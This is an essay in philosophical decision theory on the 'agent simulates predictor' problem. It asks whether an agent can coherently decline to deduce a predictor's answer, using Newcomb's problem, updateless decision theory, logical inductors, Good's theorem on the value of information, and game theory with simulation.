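# Whether an agent can coherently decide not to deduce an easily derivable fact

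## A predictor whose answer the agent can work out

Decision theorists mostly treat extra information as harmless at worst, because an agent that learns something useless can carry on as before. A small group of problems challenges that assumption. In each, a predictor rewards the agent for making a certain choice, the agent has everything it needs to work out what the predictor has predicted, and working it out would lead the agent to make the other choice. The obvious response is to avoid working out the prediction, but it is much less clear that an agent can do this coherently when the answer is a short deduction away and its reason for avoiding the deduction already hints at the answer.

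### Newcomb's problem

These problems descend from Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a standard version. An agent faces two boxes. The visible box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor that has been right 99% of the time put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that the agent would leave the visible box behind. The predictor has since left, and the contents of the boxes are fixed. The agent can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing).

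| | Predictor's answer: one box | Predictor's answer: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent one-boxes** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Agent two-boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Within either column, two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing. In the two cells where the predictor is right, one-boxing pays $999,000 more than two-boxing. The long dispute over the problem is about which comparison should guide the choice.

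Evidential decision theorists use the second comparison. They rank an act by how good the news would be that one had done it. With a predictor this accurate, the news of having one-boxed is worth $990,000 on average, and the news of having two-boxed is worth $11,000. Causal decision theorists rank an act by what it brings about. They say that the agent should take the extra $1,000 however likely the opaque box is to be full, because the agent cannot now change its contents. They know that they will usually get only $1,000, and their standard defence is that the predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this defence because the predictor responds only to the act it foresees, not to how the agent arrives at it. Evidential theorists face a difficulty of their own in the smoking lesion problem, where a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. Smoking itself does no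 harm in this problem, yet the evidential agent gives it up because smoking would be bad news. Both kinds of agent go wrong in the next problem, so one can see the mistake there without taking a side.

### The agent runs the predictor

In Newcomb's problem, the agent knows how reliable the predictor is but cannot check what it predicted. Gary Drescher, a writer on decision theory, proposed a variant in which the agent can check. The predictor has too little computing power to simulate the agent step by step, so it reasons from general facts about the agent, such as which decision theory it uses and how much computing power it has. The agent has far more computing power, so it can reproduce the predictor's reasoning in full and learn the prediction before it chooses.

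The problem is called "agent simulates predictor". Vladimir Slepnev, writing as cousin_it (2010), put it second on a list of five open problems in the discussion of *Another attempt to explain UDT*. He later gave it its own post on LessWrong, a discussion forum. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) dates that post to 19 May 2011.

For this agent the predictor's answer is a logical fact, meaning that it follows from what the agent already has. The agent can find the answer by running the program, without any further observation. But as Soares and Fallenstein point out, a reasoner can have a program's full code and know every rule of logic, and still not know what the program returns. This is called logical uncertainty. It conflicts with the usual theory of probability, whose axioms give every logical truth a probability of 1, so that an agent that satisfied them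 perfectly would never be unsure of a sum. Every real reasoner is unsure of most sums until it has done them, and in 2014 Soares and Fallenstein judged that nobody yet had a satisfactory account of how to reason under this uncertainty.

Suppose the agent runs the predictor. If the answer is "one box", the opaque box is full, and the agent takes both boxes because that pays $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000. If the answer is "two boxes", the opaque box is empty, and the agent again takes both because that pays $1,000 rather than nothing. Since the agent takes both boxes in either case, the predictor doesn't need to know which answer the agent will find. It predicts two boxes and leaves the opaque box empty. The agent correctly learns that the box is empty, takes both boxes and gets $1,000. Neither makes a calculation error, but an agent too weak to run the predictor could have received $1,000,000.

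Surprisingly, the evidential agent does no better here than the causal one. Before it runs the predictor, choosing one box is evidence that the box is full. Once it has the predictor's answer, that answer screens off the choice from the box, because the probability that the box is full is then 0 or 1 whatever the agent does. The two acts now differ only by the visible $1,000, so the agent prefers to take both boxes.

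### Policies and updateless choice

A third kind of agent seems well suited to this situation. Describing it requires the notion of a policy, a rule that specifies what to do for each thing one might learn. An agent that will learn the predictor's answer before choosing has four possible policies. It can one-box regardless of the answer, two-box regardless of the answer, do what the predictor predicted, or do the opposite.

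An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned anything, even after it learns more. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a case of blackmail. A researcher who can predict a wealthy trading program has written a virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the program pays $100 million within a day. The researcher dislikes risk and will release the virus only if quite sure of payment. If the program decides after seeing the virus, it will pay, because $100 million is less than $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. If the program instead compares policies beforehand, it can work out that a policy of refusing whenever a virus appears will keep the researcher from releasing one. It adopts that policy and would still refuse if it saw the virus.

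In its original form, updateless decision theory has the agent update on what it computes, including the predictor's answer, even though it does not update on what it observes. Wei Dai proposed the theory in 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. The agent he described relies on a "mathematical intuition module", which estimates how likely various computations are to return particular outputs. In one of his examples, the agent decides to hand over $100 because the module estimates that this choice makes a certain prediction routine more likely to return "give $100". The agent's choice influences the prediction through that estimate. But if the module is powerful enough to run the prediction routine to its end, the routine's output becomes certain, and no choice by the agent can make it more or less likely.

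Dai spelled out the consequence some thirteen years later, in a reply in cousin_it's thread. The predictor can reason that the agent is not updateless about logical facts, and that with enough computing power the agent will inevitably simulate the predictor, update on the result, and then prefer two boxes whatever the result was. So the predictor should predict two boxes. Dai still considered the problem open. The obvious lesson was that the agent should also be updateless about logic, but he did not know how to achieve that without running into other difficulties.

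Dai was answering an old objection from Vladimir Nesov, another contributor to the thread. Nesov had argued that the predictor in this problem might as well be a rock with "two boxes" written on it, because the problem simply stipulates its output, which does not depend on the agent's decision. An agent that meets such a rock, he argued, loses nothing by taking both boxes. Drescher had replied at the time that the output fails to depend on the decision only in the sense of "depend" that updateless decision theory defines, and that the problem casts doubt on whether that sense is the right one for making decisions. Dai's point is that the predictor, unlike a rock, reasons about the agent. As I would put it, a predictor of this kind would return a different answer about an agent of a different design.

 

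Yudkowsky and Soares call a dilemma unfair when it directly rewards or punishes agents for the procedure by which they decide. In Drescher's problem, the money still depends on the predicted act, but the predictor can foresee only acts that result from reasoning it can follow. If an agent one-boxed after an enormous computation, the predictor might well fail to foresee it, and the agent would then find the opaque box empty. How the agent thinks therefore affects its payoff, but only by affecting what the predictor can foresee.

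The pattern also appears without boxes, in a game of Slepnev's that Soares and Fallenstein retell. A human and an updateless agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers sum to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote; otherwise both receive nothing. The agent can simulate the human completely. The human, who knows little about the agent except that it predicts very well, writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, its best reply. Again the better predictor gets the smaller payoff by responding sensibly to what it has worked out.

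### Two pairings of proof systems

So far the trap rests on a loose contrast between a strong agent and a weak predictor. One formal version, from the posts collected in LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor*, distinguishes how long a party can search for proofs from how strong its axioms are. It uses two axiom systems, Peano arithmetic and ZFC. Peano arithmetic is a theory of the whole numbers, and it is strong enough to check any finite run of a program. ZFC, the usual foundation for set theory, is stronger. It can prove that Peano arithmetic is sound, meaning that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true, but Peano arithmetic cannot prove the same of ZFC.

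The agent always starts by looking for a proof that one of its acts yields $1,001,000. If it finds none, it tries $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and it performs the act in the first proof it finds. If every search fails, it takes both boxes. The predictor looks for a proof that the agent one-boxes or a proof that it two-boxes, and it fills the opaque box only if it finds a proof of one-boxing.

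Suppose the agent reasons in ZFC, and the predictor reasons in Peano arithmetic but searches longer for proofs. This agent one-boxes and gets the million. Because ZFC proves Peano arithmetic sound, the agent can prove that if the predictor finds a proof of one-boxing, the agent will one-box. Conversely, if the agent one-boxes, Peano arithmetic can prove this by writing out the agent's run, which is finite. So the box is full exactly when the agent one-boxes, which gives the agent its proof that one-boxing yields $1,000,000. The agent will not first find a proof that some action yields $1,001,000. If it did, it would take that action and not receive that sum, so ZFC would have proved a falsehood.

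With the systems exchanged, the predictor searches in ZFC up to a fixed limit, and the agent searches in Peano arithmetic for long enough to outlast it. The predictor's entire run is then a finite computation that the agent can write out. If the run ends with a full box, the agent finds a proof that two-boxing yields $1,001,000. If it ends with an empty box, the highest payoff the agent can prove is $1,000, from two-boxing. The agent takes both boxes in either case. ZFC is strong enough to prove this in advance, so the predictor, having proved that the agent two-boxes, leaves the box empty.

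The winning agent has grounds for trusting its predictor and cannot out-compute it. The losing agent can out-compute its predictor, but cannot prove from its own axioms that the predictor's axioms are consistent. One could argue that the losing agent is right to two-box, since it cannot prove that the predictor is reliable, but this seems to me only a partial defence.

The losing agent proves that one-boxing would yield nothing, but has no matching proof that one-boxing would yield a million. This asymmetry arises because the agent computed that the box is empty, not because it doubts the predictor's axioms.

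The winning case also does not directly help the agent in Drescher's problem, because that agent is defined as having the longer search. It would help if an agent that could run a long search were able to behave like an agent with a short one.

### "Then I will not work it out"

In cousin_it's 2010 thread, a commenter called ata suggested that if you expect predicting the predictor to make you two-box and lose, you could choose not to predict it, decide in the usual way, and one-box. The predictor would correctly foresee that you weren't going to obtain its answer by simulation, and would fill the box. On this proposal, the agent can choose whether to compute the predictor's answer, and it chooses not to because it would lose the million by doing so.

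Slepnev objected that no existing theory produced the plan, not that the plan would fail. He wrote that the challenge was to find a general theory that handled this case automatically, and that the formal versions of updateless decision theory then available had "no concept of 'stop thinking'". While such an agent searches for proofs, it does not know that it will use only a small fraction of its resources, so it never finds the proof that one-boxing goes with a prediction of one-boxing. He also agreed with Drescher that a human can win in this situation even though an agent following the theory cannot, and that nobody yet fully understood the implications. Nesov returned to the thread years later and said that he had come to prefer a version in which the agent can simulate the predictor but doesn't have to, and doesn't have to use the result in any particular way. Abstaining makes sense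 as a choice only in a version like Nesov's, because in Dai's version the agent inevitably simulates the predictor.

Even with this option, two doubts remain. One is that the agent's reason for abstaining reveals the predictor's answer. The agent abstains because it expects an abstaining agent to one-box and the predictor to foresee this. But if the predictor foresees one-boxing, its answer is "one box" and the opaque box is full. An agent that trusts its own plan can draw that conclusion without running the predictor's code. It then knows what it meant to avoid knowing, and has the argument that taking both boxes would gain it an extra $1,000.

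The other doubt is whether an agent can avoid deducing a fact that is so easy to derive. I can avoid learning how a coin landed by leaving the room, but leaving would not stop me from deducing something from what I already know.

 

The agent has no such distance from a logical fact. It already has the predictor's program and is thinking hard about what that program does, which is a fair part of the way to running it. The agent lacks the answer only because it has not yet taken certain steps in its reasoning, and it may not recognise one of those steps until it has taken it.

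A formal model of reasoning under logical uncertainty makes this doubt more pressing. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to logical statements and improves them the longer it runs. It works like a betting market. A share in a statement such as "this program returns 1" pays $1 if the statement is true, and the share's price is the statement's probability. Simple programs called traders buy and sell shares, each using its own method to spot wrong prices, while a slower process works through proofs to establish which statements are true. The inductor sets prices so that no trader in a very broad class can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. As a result, prices respond to any pattern a trader can exploit, often long before a proof arrives. An inductor could therefore assign a high probability to "the predictor's answer is two boxes" without anyone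 having run the predictor.

Such a system can be more or less ignorant of a fact, and its ignorance decreases as it runs. Ignorance can also vary within the system at a given moment. *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* says that traders can "know" some facts about computations before the inductor itself does. The model also provides no way to disregard a fact once the prices reflect it. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, in which agent and predictor each have their own inductor, lists "No Updatelessness for Computations" as the second obstacle. In the case that motivates it, the agent has a single bit that a much more powerful predictor lacks, and a large reward depends on what the predictor expects the agent to do. To act from ignorance of the predictor's answer, an agent would have to go back to prices from an earlier stage of the market, before they began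 to reflect the answer.

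## What working out the answer is worth

We can ask how much an agent should want to avoid working out the predictor's answer, whether or not it can avoid it. If we treat working out the answer as an act like any other, its value is the payoff the agent can expect if it works out the answer and then chooses, minus the payoff it can expect if it chooses without doing so. If this value is negative, the agent has a reason not to work out the answer.

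Researchers on metareasoning, the study of how a reasoner should choose what to think about, use a similar quantity. In 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the agent's decision, minus a penalty for the resources the computation uses. In a typical model of this kind, every step of thought carries a small penalty, the agent receives its only outside reward when it stops thinking and acts, and the thinking has no effect on the outside world. Such an agent can waste time by thinking, but it cannot expect thinking to make its decision worse. The agent in Drescher's problem has computing power to spare, so the penalty for running the predictor is close to zero. If running it still has a negative value, the loss must come from a possibility these models leave out, which is that the world differs depending on what the agent thinks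 about.

### Good's theorem

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good gave the standard argument that free information cannot hurt. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts his proof that a coherent agent in Leonard Savage's decision theory always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. Frank Ramsey had reached the same result decades earlier in a note published long after his death, *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey, 1990). Torsell finds another forerunner in a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson.

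The proof is short. An agent that chooses now must pick one act and live with it whatever the evidence would have been. An agent that looks first can pick a separate act for each possible finding. Since it is free to pick the same act every time, it can do no worse. Write Cr for the agent's probabilities, *h* for the states of the world that matter to the payoff, *p* for the possible findings, and u(*a*, *h*) for the payoff of act *a* in state *h*. Then:

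Σₚ maxₐ Σₕ Cr(*h* and *p*) · u(*a*, *h*) ≥ maxₐ Σₚ Σₕ Cr(*h* and *p*) · u(*a*, *h*)

The left side is the value of looking and then choosing, and the right side is the value of choosing without looking. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare the left side to a government that sets the best tax regime for each State separately, and the right side to one that must impose a single regime on the whole country.

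They also use a bet on a horse, which wins or loses $1. Suppose the horse has an even chance, so the bet is worth nothing on average. A tipster forecasts a win half the time, and the horse wins 80% of those races and 20% of the others. An agent that listens will bet only after a favourable forecast. That bet is worth 60 cents on average, and the agent makes it half the time, so the tip is worth 30 cents. The tip will sometimes mislead, but the theorem concerns only what the agent can expect beforehand.

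The inequality is derived for an agent that maximises expected utility, revises its probabilities by conditioning on what it learns, and is sure in advance that it will keep doing both. Looking must be free, and the possible findings must be mutually exclusive and cover every case. Looking must also not affect any event on which an act's success depends, although it may affect the agent's beliefs about such events.

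Ahmed and Salow dispute two of these. One of their counterexamples is an unmarked clock, which a person can read only to within one position on either side. If the hand points to 52, a glance leaves 51, 52 and 53 open, and two of those three are odd. Someone who glances and then bets on odd or even will therefore bet wrong every time. Good's proof does not apply because the findings overlap. Their other counterexample concerns people who dislike variability in a gamble's payoffs and so don't maximise expected utility. Neither difficulty arises with the predictor. Its answer is either "one box" or "two boxes", so the findings don't overlap, and the agent cares only about expected dollars.

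The remaining assumption is that the state of the world does not depend on whether the agent looks. It fails in Newcomb Revelation, a case from *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*. The agent faces Newcomb's problem but is first offered a look inside the opaque box, and the predictor has taken the agent's response to this offer into account. Suppose the agent is convinced that it will decline to look and will one-box, so it is nearly certain the box is full. Good's formula weights the best payoff available after each finding by the agent's present probability of that finding. The agent would take both boxes if it found the opaque one full, so the formula values looking at close to $1,001,000. But an agent that looks will take both boxes, and a good predictor will have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty, so looking is worth about $1,000.

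A repaired proof for an evidential agent needs two conditions in place of Good's one. First, each finding must be as probable if the agent looks as it is if the agent performs any of its acts without looking. Second, given the finding, each act must have the same prospects whether or not the agent knows the finding. The second condition fails for a crime novel, since learning the villain's name spoils the book whoever the villain is. It holds for the boxes, because a full box contains a million dollars whatever the agent knows, but the first condition fails, because a full box is probable if the agent one-boxes without looking and improbable if the agent looks. The first condition also fails in Drescher's problem, since running the predictor's program gives the agent the same information as opening the lid.

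### The calculation in dollars

Against a perfect predictor, an agent that computes the answer gets $1,000, and one that abstains and then one-boxes gets $1,000,000. Computing the answer is therefore worth −$999,000.

If the predictor is right 99% of the time about both kinds of agent, the average payoffs are the same as in the original Newcomb's problem. The computing agent two-boxes and gets an average of $11,000, while the abstaining agent one-boxes and gets an average of $990,000. The value of computing is then −$979,000. If these averages guided the agent's choice, it would pay up to $979,000 to prevent itself from working out the answer.

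| Plan | Perfect predictor | Predictor right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| **Compute, then take both boxes** | $1,000 | $11,000 |
| **Abstain, then take one box** | $1,000,000 | $990,000 |
| **Abstain, then take both boxes** | $1,000 | $11,000 |
| **Compute, then take one box whatever the answer** | $1,000,000 | $990,000 |

Working out the answer makes an agent worse off only if knowing it changes which boxes the agent takes. An agent that takes both boxes either way does no better by not working out the answer. An agent that takes only one box whatever it finds does as well as one that takes one box without working out the answer, provided the predictor foresees both equally well.

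The two reliabilities need not be equal. Let *p* be the chance that the predictor is right about an agent that abstains and one-boxes, and *q* the chance that it is right about an agent that computes and two-boxes. Then:

value of computing = $1,000 − $1,000,000 × (*p* + *q* − 1)

The first term is what the agent gains by knowing the answer if the box's contents are the same whether or not it computes, because it then takes the visible $1,000 as well. Good's theorem covers this term. The second term is the drop in the probability that the box is full, from *p* if the agent abstains to 1 − *q* if it computes, multiplied by $1 million. Good's assumption sets this term to zero.

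If *p* and *q* are equal, computing has zero value at a reliability of 0.5005 and negative value above it, so a predictor barely better than a coin toss is enough to make the answer worth avoiding. Lewis (1979) derived this figure in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, where he asked how reliable a predictor must be before the two sides in Newcomb's problem disagree. He averages the agent's estimates of the predictor's reliability when the agent takes the thousand and when it declines. Taking the thousand has the lower evidential expected value exactly when this average exceeds (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. The same threshold applies to computing because the agent who computes always takes the thousand and the agent who abstains declines it.

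Because Lewis's threshold applies to an average, it also covers a predictor that is worse at foreseeing agents that compute, as one with little computing power might be. If *p* stays at 0.99 and *q* falls to 0.5, the predictor is only guessing about computing agents. They then average $501,000, which is still $489,000 less than agents that don't compute. Computing agents would average more only if *q* fell below 0.011, which would require the predictor to mistake nearly all of them for one-boxers.

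Drescher's predictor gives no reason to hope for this, since its general argument for "two boxes" takes little computing power to follow. It is more plausible that the predictor is weak in the other direction and can't tell when an agent with the power to compute will abstain. Abstaining is the better choice only if the predictor can foresee it. If the predictor leaves the box empty for every agent that could compute, then *p* is 0 and *q* is 1. The abstaining agent gets nothing and the computing agent gets $1,000, so computing is worth exactly the $1,000 that Good's theorem would lead one to expect.

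### Who has a reason to abstain

These averages describe how different kinds of agents fare. Whether an agent already facing the boxes treats the averages as a reason depends on its decision rule.

A causal agent expects neither to gain nor to lose by working out the answer, since it takes both boxes either way. Let *c* be its probability that the million-dollar box is full. Beforehand, it expects $1,000 plus *c* times $1,000,000, whether or not it goes on to compute the answer.

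Causal agents should sometimes refuse information, as in two cases from *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*. In the first, a reliable predictor has filled a black box and a white box according to whether she expected the agent to look out of the window. If she expected it to look, she put $1 in the black box and nothing in the white. If she didn't, she put $2 in the white box and nothing in the black. The agent thinks the two predictions equally likely. If it doesn't look, it will take the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If it looks, it will become confident that the predictor expected it to, and will take the black box, which is worth 50 cents by its present estimate. In the second case, a psychologist has put $1 in whichever box she thinks the agent would take if it had no evidence favouring either. Reading a note that is 90% likely to name the right box would lower the agent's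 expected winnings from $1 to 90 cents, so it should leave the note unread.

In both cases the information would move a causal agent from one act to another. The predictor's answer can't do that, since a causal agent takes both boxes under either answer. Even if the agent could decide, before the predictor set to work, not to deduce the answer, it would still take both boxes, and the predictor would foresee that. Such an agent should want something that commits it to one-boxing, and not knowing the answer wouldn't be enough.

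An evidential agent has a reason not to work out the answer. Before computing anything, it expects $990,000 if it abstains and $11,000 if it computes, because it predicts that it would take both boxes once it knew the answer. If it expected to take only one box regardless, computing would not lower its expected payoff.

A causal theorist will find this perverse, because the agent is refusing free information about a box whose contents it cannot change. But the causal agent also refuses free information in the window and note cases, so that cannot be the whole complaint. The remaining disagreement is the old one about whether good news is a reason to act.

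### Games in which one player can simulate another

The causal agent is indifferent because the predictor has already acted. If the other party has not yet moved, even a causal agent can be worse off because it is able to compute. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) study this in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* by adding one option to ordinary two-player games. The first player may pay a fixed cost to simulate the second, learn what the second will do, and make the best reply.

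The value of learning the other player's action by simulation is the simulator's average payoff when it can reply to each action separately, minus the best average payoff it could get with a single reply to the whole mixture. This value is never negative, for the same reason as in Good's proof. But the definition treats the other player's strategy as fixed, and a player who expects to be simulated may choose a different one.

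In the following game, the first number in each cell goes to the player who can simulate.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the second player always does better with Left, so the first player replies with Down and gets 2. If the second player expects the first to simulate her, she knows that Left will be met with Down, which gives her 1, and Right with Up, which gives her 2. She therefore plays Right, and the first player gets only 1. Kovařík and colleagues conclude that simulation can hurt the simulator even when it is free and optional. When simulation is free, the old equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing only their own) still exists alongside the new one, so the harm is possible but not certain. If someone pays the first player to simulate, the old equilibrium disappears.

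The ability to simulate the other player can also hurt both players. In one example, a man proposes a joint business to a woman, and each stands to gain 100 if she accepts. She would then keep her share in an account protected by a four-letter password. If he guesses the password, his payoff rises to 200 and hers falls to −10, but if he guesses wrong, he goes to jail and his payoff is −999. If he can't simulate her, he won't try to guess, and the business goes ahead. If he can easily simulate her, he would learn the password and steal the money, so she declines. Like the agent with the boxes, he loses a profitable deal because the other party can predict how he would use the information.

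Simulation is not always harmful. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, it can't leave the simulator worse off in equilibrium. It can also help both sides when distrust is the only obstacle to cooperation. In one example, Alice considers letting a company's AI manage her $100,000, but the company may have instructed the AI to steal it. If she can't check the AI, she declines. If she can test it for $7,000, there is an equilibrium in which she gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000. Kovařík and colleagues prove that, barring certain ties in the payoffs, every game of this type has an equilibrium in which both sides gain once simulation is cheap enough.

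That result depends on what the simulation reveals. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) let the simulator learn only the probabilities of the other player's actions, and the benefit in the simple trust game disappears. The second player can lower its rate of cooperation until trusting it is barely worthwhile, at about 83% in their version. The first player then cannot earn back the cost of simulating, and walks out as before. They prove more generally that this weaker kind of simulation adds no equilibrium that is better for both players whenever the simulated player sees the other's move before acting. But it can do more good than full simulation where cooperation requires privacy, because a partner who learned only that the password was random could not steal anything.

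None of these theorems applies directly to Newcomb's problem. As Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out, predictors in the literature on that problem usually follow a fixed rule and have no interests of their own. But the games distinguish the value of using a simulation from the value of being able to simulate. The first is never negative when the other player's behaviour is fixed, but the second can be, because the other player takes the ability into account. The same distinction applies to Newcomb's boxes. For any given content of the box, knowing the answer gains the agent $1,000, but being an agent that will know it costs nearly $1 million.

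### An agent that chooses policies

The last plan in the table of payoffs is to compute the answer and then take one box whatever it is. An agent that has decided on this response in advance loses nothing by computing. Its payoff shows that learning the answer does harm only if the agent is still free to react to it. How an agent could make and keep such a decision is a separate question.

Ahmed and Salow defend a principle, Conditionality, that fits this agent better than Good's theorem does. Under this principle, a rational agent will make its act depend on the true answer to a question whenever it can do so without giving anything up, and it need not learn the answer. For example, someone betting on a coin might program a computer to bet heads if it rains tomorrow and tails if it doesn't, and never find out whether it rained. The possible arrangements include betting heads in either case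 and betting tails in either case, so the best arrangement is at least as good as the best simple bet. This argument assumes only that the agent can rank its options consistently, which is much less than Good's proof assumes.

Deriving Good's theorem from Conditionality requires the further assumption that an agent who learns the answer and then chooses will end up with the arrangement it would have picked beforehand. Ahmed and Salow show that this assumption fails for people who dislike variability. It also fails for the evidential agent with the boxes, which beforehand ranks one-boxing under both answers highest but takes both boxes after learning either answer.

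Good's theorem also has a version for agents that choose policies, which comes from the debate over updateless choice. The agent's uncertainty is divided into a fact it could learn now and whatever will vary when a predictor asks what the agent would have done had things gone otherwise. If the agent's reward depends on the policy it has chosen and on how the second part turns out, learning the first part before choosing a policy for the second never lowers the expected reward. The proof is Good's, with policies in place of acts. The agent could have adopted the same policy after every finding, so adopting the best one for each finding can't be worse.

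An example shows how much such information can be worth. A predictor will look at a random bit. If the bit is 0, the predictor asks the agent for $1. If the bit is 1, the predictor pays the agent $2, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on a 0. Both values are equally likely, so an agent that always pays expects half of $2 minus half of $1, or $0.50. Before the game starts, the agent may look at a second bit, a clue that matches the first 75% of the time.

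If the clue is 1, a policy of paying is worth 0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1 = $1.25. If the clue is 0, the same policy is worth 0.25 × $2 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.25, so the agent does better to refuse and get nothing. An agent that looks at the clue and pays only if it is 1 expects half of $1.25, or $0.625. Paying regardless of the clue is worth $0.50 on average, so the clue is worth $0.125, even to an agent that must not react to the main bit.

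When the main bit is 1, the predictor considers what the agent would do if it were 0. The calculation assumes that the agent sees the same clue in this hypothetical as in reality. If the predictor instead always imagines the clue as 0, an agent that uses the clue would refuse to pay in the hypothetical and so never receive the $2. It would still pay $1 in the one case in eight where the real clue is 1 and the real bit is 0. Its expected payoff would be −$0.125, against $0.50 for an agent that always pays. Using the clue would therefore lower the agent's expected payoff by 62.5 cents, so it should choose its policy without looking at the clue.

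The proof requires one set of probabilities for the findings that holds for every policy. The predictor's own answer can't satisfy this condition. While a clue has the same chance of being 1 whatever policy the agent adopts, the predictor's answer comes from asking what the agent would do, so its probability depends on the policy. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the probability that it answers "one box" is 0.99 if the agent always one-boxes and 0.01 if the agent always two-boxes.

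An agent that overlooked this might give each answer a probability of one half. It would then calculate that choosing after it learned the answer would bring $1,001,000 half the time and $1,000 the other half, an average of $501,000, while always one-boxing would average $500,000. Computing the answer would appear to gain the agent $1,000, but against this predictor the agent loses $979,000 by doing so.

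## How the reason for abstaining already predicts the answer

At 99% reliability, an evidential agent expects $979,000 more if it abstains than if it computes. To act on this difference, it has to consider what it would do after computing, what it will do if it abstains, and how the predictor will have responded. In doing so, it is already reasoning about the predictor's answer, and this reasoning seems to settle what the answer is.

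### From the plan to the answer

The agent's reasoning has three steps.

1. If I compute, I will take both boxes whatever I find. The predictor will have foreseen this, so the answer would be "two boxes".
2. So I will abstain and take one box. The predictor will have foreseen this too, so the answer is "one box".
3. Then the opaque box is full, and taking both boxes would get me $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000.

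By now the agent has run none of the predictor's program, but it holds the belief it abstained to avoid. If it acts on that belief and takes both boxes, the predictor will have predicted that too, and the agent gets $1,000. An agent that notices this will return to its plan of taking one box, expect a full box again, and again find taking both boxes $1,000 better, so its reasoning never settles on a choice.

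This leaves the agent with a dilemma. If expecting a full box is enough to make it take both boxes, abstaining was useless, because the agent ends up in the same position as if it had computed the answer. If it expects a full box and still takes only one, abstaining was unnecessary, because it could apparently have computed the answer, found "one box", and still taken one box.

The dilemma depends on the assumption that an agent expecting a full box will respond the same way however it came to expect one. This is false for an evidential agent.

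### Two grounds for expecting a full box

An evidential agent evaluates each act by the probability of a full box given that act. If it abstains and the predictor is right 99% of the time, these probabilities are:

P(full, given one-boxing) = 0.99

P(full, given two-boxing) = 0.01

If the opaque box is 99% likely to be full when the agent takes one box and 1% likely when it takes both, one-boxing yields $990,000 on average and two-boxing yields $11,000. Suppose the agent is 95% sure that it will keep to its plan of taking one box. Its overall probability for a full box is then 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.941. The agent therefore expects a full box, but it doesn't use this average to evaluate either option. It uses 0.99 when it considers taking one box and 0.01 when it considers taking both.

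If it has instead computed "one box", that answer screens off the choice, and both probabilities are 1.

| What the agent has done | Chance of a full box if it takes one | Chance of a full box if it takes both | Value of taking one | Value of taking both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Abstained** | 99% | 1% | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| **Computed "one box"** | 100% | 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| **Computed "two boxes"** | 0% | 0% | $0 | $1,000 |
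| **Computed "one box", but the machine that fills the box fails 1% of the time** | 99% | 99% | $990,000 | $991,000 |

In the last row, the agent with the faulty machine takes both boxes, even though it is exactly as confident of the million as an abstaining agent that is sure to take one box. They choose differently because only the abstaining agent would lose that confidence if it changed its mind. Similarly, a student who expects to pass an exam because she plans to study does not conclude that she can skip studying.

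So an evidential agent can expect a full box and take one box, even if it would have taken both after computing. For this agent, abstaining is neither useless nor unnecessary. The third step is wrong because it evaluates taking both boxes with the probability of a full box given the plan to take one.

The agent would still take only one box after seeing fairly reliable evidence about what the box contains. Suppose it gets a hint that is right 95% of the time, whatever the box contains and whatever the agent then does. If the hint is "full", the chance of a full box given two-boxing rises from 1% to about 16%. Two-boxing is then worth about $162,000, against more than $999,000 for one-boxing. The agent would switch to two-boxing only if the hint were wrong less than about once in 99,000 times. A hint of "empty" would have to be just as reliable to have the same effect.

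### When the agent is certain of its choice

The abstaining agent doesn't take both boxes because it assigns a 1% probability to the box being full given that it two-boxes. This conditional probability is usually defined as the probability that the agent takes both boxes and the box is full, divided by the probability that it takes both boxes. If the agent becomes certain that it will take one box, both probabilities are zero and the ratio is undefined.

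If the agent has any doubt about whether it will take both boxes, the conditional probability of finding the box full given that it takes both is defined again. Suppose the agent gives itself one chance in a million of taking both boxes, and one in a hundred million of taking both and finding the box full. The conditional probability is the second number divided by the first, which is still 1%.

One could also treat conditional probability as basic instead of defining it as a ratio. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, find this approach in Frank Ramsey, who thought that a person can have a degree of belief in *q* given *p* without a definite degree of belief in *p*. The agent can then assign a probability to the box being full given an act it is certain not to perform. But its other beliefs no longer determine that probability. Certainty that it will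 take one box is compatible with either 99% or 1%. The agent would have to get the figure from what it knows about the predictor, such as the predictor's record with agents that took both boxes.

Such a record may mislead an agent that is nearly sure of its plan, because its departures from the plan may be unusual. If it picked up both boxes by accident, the predictor would probably not have foreseen the accident, and the box would be full. But if the agent changed its mind for a reason, the predictor might well have foreseen that.

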